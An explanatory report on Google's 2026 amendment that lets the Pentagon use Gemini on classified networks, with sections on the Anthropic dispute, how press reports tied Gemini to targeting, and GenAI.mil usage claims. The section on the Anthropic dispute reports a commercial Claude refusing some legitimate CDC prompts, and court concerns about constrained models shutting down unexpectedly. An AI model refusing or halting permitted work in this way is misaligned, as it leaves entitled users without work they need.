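# Reported military uses of Gemini under Google's classified Pentagon deal

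## What did Google agree to, and what must a reader know to follow the reports?

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google and the US Department of Defense amended an existing contract so that the department could use Gemini on classified networks, the government computer networks that carry secret and top-secret information. Gemini is Google's family of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, and it can also process images, audio and video. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and most people call it the Pentagon. Google confirmed the amendment to Bloomberg, and a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement. The signing time, 4 p.m., comes from one unnamed person in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

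The Information, a technology news site, first reported the deal on Tuesday 28 April. Its source, again a single person, gave the deal's central phrase: the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters, whose account The Jerusalem Post carried, could not verify the report at first. But a Pentagon official soon confirmed the "lawful use" language in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), as did an unnamed source in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

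The phrase "any lawful government purpose" gives the Pentagon very wide permission to use Gemini. An ordinary business customer has to obey both the law and the supplier's rules on acceptable use. For the Pentagon, the law is the main limit, although the contract reportedly also has some wording on human oversight. The phrase is not evidence of how the Pentagon actually uses Gemini.

### How Google got there

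In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage and help find targets. Employees protested, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract. According to Fortune (2026), the episode left Google wary of any project that would help the defence industry.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which was the most the Pentagon could spend, not an amount it had promised. The office wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out several steps of a job by itself, using tools such as a database or search. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for generative AI on unclassified work, with Gemini as the first model.

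On 16 April 2026 The Information reported that Google and the Pentagon were discussing a contract for "all lawful uses" in classified settings. During the talks Google proposed adding wording to keep its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons unless there was "appropriate" human oversight and control. The two sides signed a deal on 27 April.

On the day of the signing, about 600 Google employees sent their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued in part that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Such networks make this plausible, but how far it is true depends on how Google delivers the model.

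### Why the Pentagon wanted more suppliers

The Pentagon needed new AI suppliers in the spring of 2026 because it was dropping Anthropic, whose model, Claude, US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth told the company on 24 February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and on 27 February he announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of contracts for sensitive systems. President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. OpenAI and xAI signed deals for classified work during the dispute, and Google followed. *DOD poised to move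 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 11 September the Pentagon was close to finishing the move. Having several suppliers on the same terms also helps the Pentagon because no single company can hold up the work by refusing.

Judge Rita Lin set out most of this history, and both sides' reasons, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Better models could resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance, which implies that "lawful" is too weak a limit. The surveillance objection applies to Google's contract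 as much as to the one Anthropic turned down.

The Pentagon's main objection was about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over them, which he believes belongs to the president and the public. According to the Washington Examiner, officials also said they did not want to conduct mass domestic surveillance or field fully autonomous weapons, but objected to a private company having the final say.

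Another reason was the risk of sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This argument fared badly before Lin. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users type. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The narrower worry that a model's training may lead it to refuse a legitimate request holds up better. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

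The litigation is split between two courts because Hegseth used two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge separately. In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. She also found the government's position odd because, days before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had threatened to make it keep working under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling essential suppliers.

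The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation before it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation was therefore in force when Google signed. On 25 September the court upheld it 2–1. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a company that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose this sort of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

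Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court issued its own. The litigation does not directly threaten Google's deal. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

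### The model, the connection and the network

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It splits its input into tokens and turns them into numbers. From all the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which developers set by training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right token more probable. More training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The model processes pictures and sound the same way once software has converted them into a suitable form.

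That basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, so a model can state something false as fluently as something true. Search tools and citations reduce this problem but do not remove it. It is also very hard to work out from the numbers why a model gave a particular answer, which is why Lin grouped Claude with other "black box" models in the order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

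Google's spokesperson described the deal as "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format for one program to send a request to another and get a reply. The Pentagon's own software can use it to send Gemini a stack of reports with an instruction, without anyone typing into a chatbot, and show the reply wherever its programmers choose, such as in a form, in a briefing slide or beside a marker on a map. The person reading the reply may not be able to tell which sentences came from a model.

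So the same access can serve a mechanic's repair log or a file on a target, depending on the software the model is connected to. In July 2025 CDAO already mentioned AI models embedded in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting, built by Palantir. It did not name the models.

Unclassified networks handle ordinary office work, some of it sensitive, and have guarded connections to the internet. Secret networks carry information whose release could seriously damage national security, and top-secret networks carry information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave" damage. Both kinds of classified network are separate from the public internet, and only people with the right clearance and a reason to see the material may use them. These users cannot reach a company's public website from a classified network, so the model has to run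 on machines that the government has approved for that level of secrecy.

Google had such machines well before the deal. When *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced the company's award, Google's air-gapped cloud, which is cut off from outside networks, already had a top-secret authorisation. It had also recently gained Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold secret data. The amendment of April 2026 added the agreement to use Gemini for classified work. This drew attention because classified networks, as Reuters noted in the story that The Jerusalem Post ran, also handle mission planning and weapons targeting.

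### Advice, weapons and the person in between

In news about military AI, decision-support systems are easy to confuse with autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system is software that informs or advises a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human action. A system with a human "in the loop" needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it.

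In an invented example, an analyst suspects that a warehouse is an ammunition depot. Her software sends Gemini six weeks of drone images, a dozen intelligence reports and a blank target file, the document that describes a possible target and the grounds for attacking it. Gemini fills in the file with a location, a description, the evidence for a depot and a note on the houses nearby. An officer reads and signs the file, and a commander later orders a strike. This is decision support with a human in the loop, because no weapon moves until people act.

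Now suppose the file goes straight to an armed drone, which attacks after two minutes unless the officer presses a stop button. The model has done the same work, but the officer is now on the loop, and the drone and its software together are an autonomous weapon.

News outlets have linked Gemini's classified role to intelligence analysis, mission planning, targeting support and possibly target identification, which means judging that an object or person is what it appears to be and may lawfully be attacked. In nearly all of these uses, a person receives Gemini's output and decides whether to act on it. Target identification fits this pattern less well because Gemini's output would itself be the judgment that an officer is supposed to make before signing off.

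These categories have a weakness, because they depend on who takes the last step and not on how much of the decision that person makes. An officer who spends an hour studying the drone images before signing is in the loop and using decision support. So is one who reads the model's summary for twenty seconds, signs, and handles the next forty files the same way. But the second officer contributes little beyond a signature, and is unlikely to notice if the model has mistaken a grain store for a depot. A promise that a human will make the final decision covers both officers equally well.

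## Which uses did the press report, and which are confirmed?

In April 2026, reporters established that the Pentagon may use Gemini for classified work, but they reported little about the specific tasks. They mentioned mission planning, weapons targeting and intelligence analysis mostly when describing classified networks or the military's use of AI in general. Some articles then attributed these uses to Gemini.

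Neither the contract's permission nor a model's presence on a network where people plan missions is evidence of what the model does there. A secret network that carries target files also carries email and briefing slides, so the Pentagon could put Gemini on one and have staff use it only to summarise meetings. Claims about the contract, classified networks and Gemini's actual work therefore need different evidence, and in April most of the evidence concerned the contract.

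### What the April stories established

The Information's reporting was about the deal's terms from the start. Woo's 16 April story on the negotiations, *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties*, relied on two people with direct knowledge of the talks. The site had one source for the signed deal twelve days later, covering both the purpose clause and the wording on human oversight.

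Bloomberg's report was better sourced but less detailed. Both sides confirmed the deal, so its existence is about as certain as anything in this story. Bloomberg described the use only as "classified military work" and wrote that many details of the deal remained unclear.

GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* summarises a third report, which cites people with knowledge of the deal for the phrase "any lawful governmental purpose". The Information reported the phrase with "government" instead of "governmental". This small difference is weak evidence that the two outlets had separate sources, which would make the purpose clause better supported than if it came from one person.

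This report cites Amrith Ramkumar's Wall Street Journal story, "Google Clears Pentagon to Use AI Tools in Classified Settings", secondhand from *Google expands Pentagon’s access to its AI after Anthropic’s refusal*. According to that article, the Journal reported contract language about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to OpenAI's, but could not establish whether the language was binding. The article doesn't mention any military task reported by the Journal. Axios wrote that Gemini "can now be used" in classified settings, which is again a statement of permission.

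That permission almost certainly covers targeting. Attacking enemy forces in an armed conflict is lawful for a military that follows the law of war, and the contract's reported objection to autonomous weapons and target selection applies only where "appropriate human oversight and control" is missing.

### How "weapons targeting" became attached to Gemini

The phrase that did most to link Gemini with lethal work comes from a background sentence by Reuters. In the version The Jerusalem Post ran, Reuters wrote that classified networks handle "a wide range of sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting". This is true and useful background, but it describes the networks, not Gemini, and Reuters did not attribute it to anyone involved in Google's deal.

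Other outlets reworded Reuters' sentence, and its meaning changed depending on where they placed the word "including". The versions below are ordered from closest to Reuters' wording to furthest from it, which may not be the order of publication.

The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* kept the original meaning. It described air-gapped systems "that handle mission planning, intelligence analysis, and weapons targeting", which adds intelligence analysis to the list but still refers to the networks. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in late May that the agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, "including applications on classified networks" that support planning and targeting. The word "including" introduces applications of Google's AI, but a careful reader can still see that the networks support the targeting.

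MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* leaves out the networks. It says Alphabet, Google's parent company, joins the other suppliers in providing models "for classified use, including mission planning and weapons targeting". Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon’s New AI Deal with Google* says Gemini is available "for purposes including logistics, cybersecurity, mission planning, and weapons targeting". The first two purposes match a statement Google gave about its government work, and the last two match Reuters' description of the networks. The writer seems to have combined them into one list of uses for Gemini.

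Even this last version is probably correct if read strictly as a statement about what is permitted. But most people will read it as news that Google and the Pentagon discussed targeting, or that the Pentagon plans to use Gemini for it, and Reuters' sentence supports neither reading. Repetition makes this worse, because someone who sees the same words in four articles may take them for four separate reports, when all four could come from one line of background.

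"Intelligence analysis" and "targeting support" have a similar origin. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, wrote that how the Pentagon might employ Gemini "isn't clear", then listed things the military already does with AI: analysing drone footage, fixing pay discrepancies, analysing intelligence and supporting targeting. The list covers military AI in general, so its last two items, taken alone, suggest a much more specific role for Gemini than ClearanceJobs described.

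The claim about target identification comes from a different, earlier source. In December 2025, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* reported that the new tool would help the department "identify and engage" military targets. Raw Story was relaying work by the journalist Jessica Burbank and Drop Site News, who had an unnamed Pentagon source and a leaked memo from Hegseth. This claim is about Gemini itself, unlike Reuters' sentence.

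Raw Story's report is still weak evidence for targeting under the April deal. It came out more than four months before Google agreed to classified use, so it cannot show what happened afterwards. The memo ordered all staff to bring the tool into their "workflows immediately", an instruction with no particular connection to targets. GenAI.mil is also a portal for unclassified work, and the Pentagon generally keeps the intelligence behind a target on classified systems. The unnamed source may have known of a real plan, or may have been describing what the Pentagon hoped to do with AI eventually.

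The most specific weapons task in the April coverage was voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on the day the classified deal became public that Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build it. The software would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February 2026 that it would go no further. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

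The Next Web's writer argues that Google is distinguishing between giving general access to its models and building particular weapons, and that this distinction may be meaningless on a classified network. This is partly right, because the Pentagon or another contractor could in principle write the drone software and connect it to Gemini through the API. But the distinction does affect who does the work, since a general model needs a good deal of engineering before it can steer anything, and Google's engineers would not do that engineering.

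### What officials have said about actual use

CNBC came closest to reporting that the Pentagon was already using Gemini on classified work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed to CNBC that the department was expanding its use of the model. A source familiar with the matter spoke about classified projects.

Two accounts of that source's remarks differ in tense. TechRadar's *‘You don’t cook a Thanksgiving turkey in the microwave’* reports that Gemini "will be used" for classified projects, while ChatAI's *DOD Expands Google AI Partnership for Classified Work Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026), a summary produced partly by AI, reports that it "is being used" in classified work. Both are second-hand paraphrases, so they can't establish whether the Pentagon had begun using Gemini this way by the end of April.

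The only direct evidence that these uses had already begun is one unnamed person's account, but the claim is at least plausible. Google Cloud had announced on 28 May 2025 that customers could use Gemini at Impact Level 6 and at the top-secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Pentagon would therefore not have had to wait for Google to build a secure version after signing, and some offices could have started within days, or even before the amendment.

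Android Authority reported Stanley's most quoted remark as a claim that Gemini was already saving "thousands of man hours on a weekly basis". The fuller quotation in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* begins "There's a lot of different things" and mentions neither Gemini nor a classified network. Stanley may well have meant Gemini, which had been on GenAI.mil since December. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon did not announce the addition of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the portal until 31 August. But Stanley was speaking within about two days of the signing, so the weekly savings the Pentagon was already counting almost certainly came from unclassified work.

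Google also gave CNBC a list of uses on the record. In the version TechRadar carried, the company's spokesperson said it supports agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects" in areas like logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The list covers everything Google does for the government, including cloud computing and security services, and the spokesperson did not mention Gemini or say which of the tasks were classified. Targeting is not on the list, but its absence is weak evidence, because a company facing a staff protest over military work has good reason to choose examples like translation and fleet maintenance.

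### The announcement of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements are for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for systems more sensitive than Level 6.

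According to the announcement, the companies' AI will "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". In other words, the Pentagon wants help combining information from many sources, showing commanders what is going on, and making decisions. The announcement also connects the agreements to the three parts of the Pentagon's AI strategy, which are warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (running a large organisation).

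The Pentagon's announcement is the best official evidence that it wants commercial AI for more than paperwork. Intelligence analysis and mission planning easily fit the stated purposes, and targeting could fit under help with decisions. But those purposes apply to the programme as a whole, and the Pentagon assigned no task to Gemini. They cannot describe what each company's product will do, because the companies include Nvidia, best known for chips, and Amazon Web Services, best known for cloud computing. The announcement states the purposes in the future tense, and its only usage figures come from GenAI.mil, where the work is unclassified.

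A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. Oracle joined the list later that day. Google had signed four days earlier, so it was presumably already on contract.

Putting a model to use also takes work after a deal is signed. At a conference in Washington, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael explained why the Pentagon could not replace Claude overnight. Defense One (2026) reported him saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on" and that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily". Google's head start on secure hardware reduces this work but does not eliminate it. People who can log in to an approved computer can use a model that runs on it, but for Gemini to help with a target file in Maven, engineers would also have to connect it to Maven,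 give it access to the right data and check that it behaves acceptably there.

### What the Pentagon planned for Gemini

Michael has come closer than Stanley to naming tasks. Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says* (2025) reports that on 8 December 2025 he said the Pentagon would introduce AI tools on a large scale within "days or weeks" to help with combat planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. The next day, Google and defence officials announced that Gemini for Government, the version of Gemini that Google sells to US agencies, would support the first department-wide rollout.

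Together, the two announcements may have been, in part, a plan to use Gemini for combat planning, but Michael was talking about AI tools in general, and the rollout that followed was GenAI.mil, on unclassified networks. Military planners do a lot of unclassified work, such as looking up doctrine or estimating how many trucks a move requires, so "combat planning" need not mean secret plans for an operation.

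Michael was more explicit in March 2026, when Google was introducing Gemini agents to automate routine jobs across the Pentagon's workforce of three million. "We're starting with unclassified because that's where most of the users are," he said, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret." *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (Bloomberg, 2026), the source of the quotation, also reports that talks with Google about classified use were already under way.

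Seven weeks before the contract allowed it, a named official, Michael, stated a plan to use a Gemini product on classified networks. The plan was for agents to do routine jobs, not targeting. On a top-secret network, those jobs could still be sensitive, such as sorting the day's intelligence reports before an analyst reads them. Michael did not specify which jobs the agents would do.

That same month, according to an earlier Breaking Defense (2026) story, Michael compared the models that might follow Claude. He said Claude was "particularly" good at coding, xAI's model was good with "real-time content", and Gemini benefited from Google's ownership of YouTube. The YouTube remark suggests that Michael saw Gemini's strength in video, which would be useful for drone footage, but this is a guess about aptitude and at most a hint about where the Pentagon might use the model.

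### Maven moves off Claude

If the Pentagon were using Gemini for targeting, the obvious place would be the Maven Smart System. Maven used Claude until the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, so another model had to replace it. On 10 September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work" had moved "months ago". Vincent included the remarks in an article reporting that the whole migration was nearly finished.

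Michael then said that people using Maven who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT "have liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and had found Grok "way faster than both of them". He mentioned Gemini in the conversation only as a hypothetical, when he was explaining the danger of relying on one supplier and asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's single model had been Gemini, "or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier".

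This leaves Gemini's role in Maven unknown. Michael did not give a full list of the models in the system, and said that each has "different attributes depending on the mission", so Gemini could be doing some of the work even though he did not mention it. He had also pushed for the change, so he was not a neutral judge of how well it had gone. Still, his statement is unusually specific for an official account of language models in the Pentagon's main targeting software, and the two replacements he named come from OpenAI and xAI. Someone who read in April that Google had agreed to supply AI for weapons targeting would probably have expected him to name a Google model.

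It also leaves open what ChatGPT and Grok do inside Maven. Maven is used for intelligence work as well as targeting, so the people who prefer a faster model could be drafting summaries or preparing strikes.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, left on 20 October after being on leave since the deal was signed. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at Google, had resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for responsible deployment in military and classified settings, EconoTimes reported. Google responded that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles. The EconoTimes article identifies no specific classified use.

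Google's employees may not know how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, told ClearanceJobs that the company "has no visibility into how the AI is deployed" on a classified network. If he is right, the people who know what Gemini does there work for the Pentagon or its contractors, and most of them may not be free to discuss it.

The table covers evidence up to October 2026. "Permitted" means the reported purpose clause covers the use. "Planned" means a named official or an official announcement described it as a future use. "Confirmed" means a named official or Google acknowledged the use on the record. "Unknown" means the sources in the row do not establish whether Gemini does this on classified networks.

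| Reported use | Who reported it | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified work in general | Bloomberg; CNBC, through TechRadar and ChatAI | Officials and Google on the deal; one unnamed source on use | Permission confirmed; date of first use unknown |
| Gemini agents for routine jobs | Bloomberg | Michael, March 2026 | Planned |
| Data synthesis and help with decisions | War Department | Announcement covering eight companies | Planned for the programme; Gemini's part unknown |
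| Intelligence analysis | Nextgov; The Next Web; ClearanceJobs | Michael on AI tools in general; descriptions of networks and of military AI | Permitted; use unknown |
| Mission planning | Nextgov; Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | Michael on AI tools in general; a description of networks | Permitted; use unknown |
| Weapons targeting and targeting support | Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post; ClearanceJobs | Descriptions of networks and of military AI | Permitted, with contract wording on human oversight; use unknown |
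| Target identification | Raw Story | Unnamed source and leaked memo about GenAI.mil, December 2025 | Permitted, with the same wording; use unknown |
| Work inside Maven | Vincent | Michael, September 2026 | Confirmed for ChatGPT and Grok; unknown for Gemini |
| Logistics, cybersecurity, translation, maintenance | CNBC, through TechRadar | Google on its government work as a whole | Confirmed for Google; unknown for Gemini on classified networks |

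## What was Gemini already doing on unclassified networks?

When Google signed the classified deal in April 2026, Pentagon staff had already been using Gemini for office work for more than four months. They used it through the GenAI.mil portal, where it was the only commercial model until the end of August. There is far more public evidence about this work than about anything on classified networks, though much of it comes from officials who championed the portal.

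### Who may use the portal, and for what

GenAI.mil is open to the Pentagon's roughly three million civilian staff, contractors and military personnel. The War Department (2025) said at the launch on 9 December 2025 that they may use it for controlled unclassified information, which is too sensitive to publish but not secret. The portal's cloud system meets Impact Level 5, one grade below the level for secret data. Users may not upload personal data. Google Cloud (2025) said it never trains its public models on the Pentagon's data.

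Most of the tasks Google Cloud suggested were paperwork: onboarding new staff, speeding up contracts, summarising policy handbooks, and extracting key terms from a statement of work, which tells a contractor what to deliver. One suggestion, "detailed risk assessments for operational planning", was closer to military operations. Hegseth said in a video, quoted in Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*, that staff could also do research, format documents and "even analyze video or imagery". Images on this portal have to be unclassified, which rules out secret drone footage but might allow a photograph of a damaged truck.

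Early users mostly used Gemini to write documents. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published about a week after the launch, describes them using it for award nominations, emails, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures, a unit's instructions for routine jobs. He drafted an outline, then told Gemini what to include and what the document had to achieve. The result covered points he had not thought of, though he stressed that someone has to proofread and fact-check its output. A reservist was less impressed with the 60-day training plans he made with Gemini, which left out standard military terms and contained some "AI slop".

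The rollout was clumsy. Staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and people in one Army office wondered whether hackers had put it there. The Pentagon had promised free training, but users told DefenseScoop they had received none. By March, 1.2 million people had used the portal, while 26,000 had completed AI training, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*.

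Training mattered partly because Gemini on the portal used web sources by default. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The War Department claimed that drawing on Google Search in this way "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. But a defence official told DefenseScoop that using web sources by default was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", and that the average user would not know to turn the setting off.

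The official's claim is probably too strong, because a web search can help when reliable public pages contain the answer. But it can do harm when the answer is in a unit's own manual and the web has only an old version or another service's manual. In June, CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil. That gives users a better source if they take the time to check Gemini's answers.

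### From chatbot to agent

On 10 March 2026 Google and the Pentagon introduced Gemini agents on the portal, including eight ready-made ones. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can continue to the next step without a new request. Engadget listed three of the ready-made agents' jobs: summarising meeting notes, building budgets, and checking proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

Staff could also use Agent Designer to make their own agents by describing the job in ordinary language, with no programming skills needed (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggested using it to write after-action reports, turn images into memos and analyse financial data.

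An after-action report records what a unit planned, what happened and what it should change. Suppose a captain has to write one after a week-long field exercise. She asks Agent Designer for an agent that will read the exercise plan and her officers' notes, put the events in order, compare them with the plan and draft a report in her battalion's format. She then uploads the plan and the notes. The agent's software sends them to Gemini, which produces a timeline, uses it to list departures from the plan, and turns the list into a report. The captain checks the report against the notes, corrects it and sends it to her commander. She can also share the agent with other captains, who upload their own notes.

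With a chatbot, the captain would probably have read the timeline before asking for the comparison. The agent saves her that step, but she loses a chance to notice a mistake. If Gemini misreads 0600 as 1600 in the timeline, the list will show a convoy arriving ten hours late, and Gemini may recommend better route planning in the report. She can still catch the error, but she has to trace it back from a recommendation that sounds sensible.

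In April, Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, announced that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). By late June, CDAO was counting "hundreds of thousands". These totals are weak evidence of useful work, because an agent built in a training class and never opened again presumably counts the same as one that an entire office relies on. The Pentagon has at least tried to make agents useful to particular units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that places technical experts in units to build AI into their work and has already worked with the 82nd Airborne Division.

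### Did 1.5 million people use it every day?

In June 2026 Michael gave the most widely repeated figures for the portal. He said the Pentagon had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users.

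The 1.5 million was almost certainly the total number of people who had ever used the portal. Eleven days after Michael spoke, CDAO said that over 1.6 million people "have used" it. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

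The number of prompts typed into the portal also fits the lower figure. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by 22 May, or about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months. Even if each person using the portal on a given day typed just one prompt, that would average only about 350,000 people a day, or just under half a million if nobody used it on weekends.

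The starting figure has a problem too. Michael dated the 80,000 to December, but Mazol said it was the number of people using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, and that they used "homebrew" models developed inside the department. Either way, the growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million compares regular or occasional users of older tools with everyone who had ever tried a new one. Growth was still very fast, since the portal had 1.1 million unique users within two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

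*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a still higher count from a senior official in late September. This count conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million if both officials were counting people over the same period. Mazol's number may have been old, because the Pentagon was already using it in August, before ChatGPT and Grok reached the portal. The senior official could also have counted visits, or counted each person once for every model they opened.

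Some of this use was compulsory, or close to it. Hegseth ordered everyone to log in, and the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandated platform. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The user count would include anyone who ran finished work through Gemini only to satisfy that rule, whether or not the work improved.

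### Did the work become faster or cheaper?

The Times of India's *Pentagon AI head ‘confirms’ Google deal with an ‘appreciation note’* presented Stanley's remark about saving "thousands of man hours" a week as a sign of Gemini's efficiency. That is a very small saving for an organisation this big. If it was 10,000 hours a week, and it all came from the 1.2 million people who had used GenAI.mil by then, each of them saved an average of 30 seconds a week.

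Michael made a much bolder claim about a single task. He said in June that AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Saving 195 hours on each of that many reports would save more than 5,000 hours a week on this task alone. So either savings as large as Michael described are rare, or Stanley was speaking loosely and the true total is much higher.

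Neither man explained how he got his figure. Michael was illustrating what an enthusiastic employee might say, and his 200 hours was an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Besides drafting such a report, someone has to collect the facts, confirm them with the offices concerned and take responsibility for the result. If the five hours leave out some of that checking, the time saved may be lost later to corrections or questions from congressional staff.

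The main evidence on quality is an anecdote. Glassman told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report to Congress, and a week later they told him it was the best they had written in five years. That assessment came from the people who wrote the report, speaking to the boss who had told them to use the tool. He did not name the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. Glassman also told DefenseScoop that there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, just as it would be hard to measure what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

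He has a point that the total is hard to measure, since nobody can rerun a year at the Pentagon without AI, but individual tasks are much easier to measure. The Pentagon could give similar reports to two groups of staff, let one group use Gemini, and time both until a supervisor accepts the work. Reviewers who don't know which reports involved Gemini could then count the errors. Stanley, Michael and Glassman gave no such comparison with their public claims, and neither did CDAO when it said users were cutting many tasks "from months to days". In the same announcement, CDAO said GAMECHANGER, a separate search tool, often cut research from months to hours, so Gemini may not account for all of the faster work.

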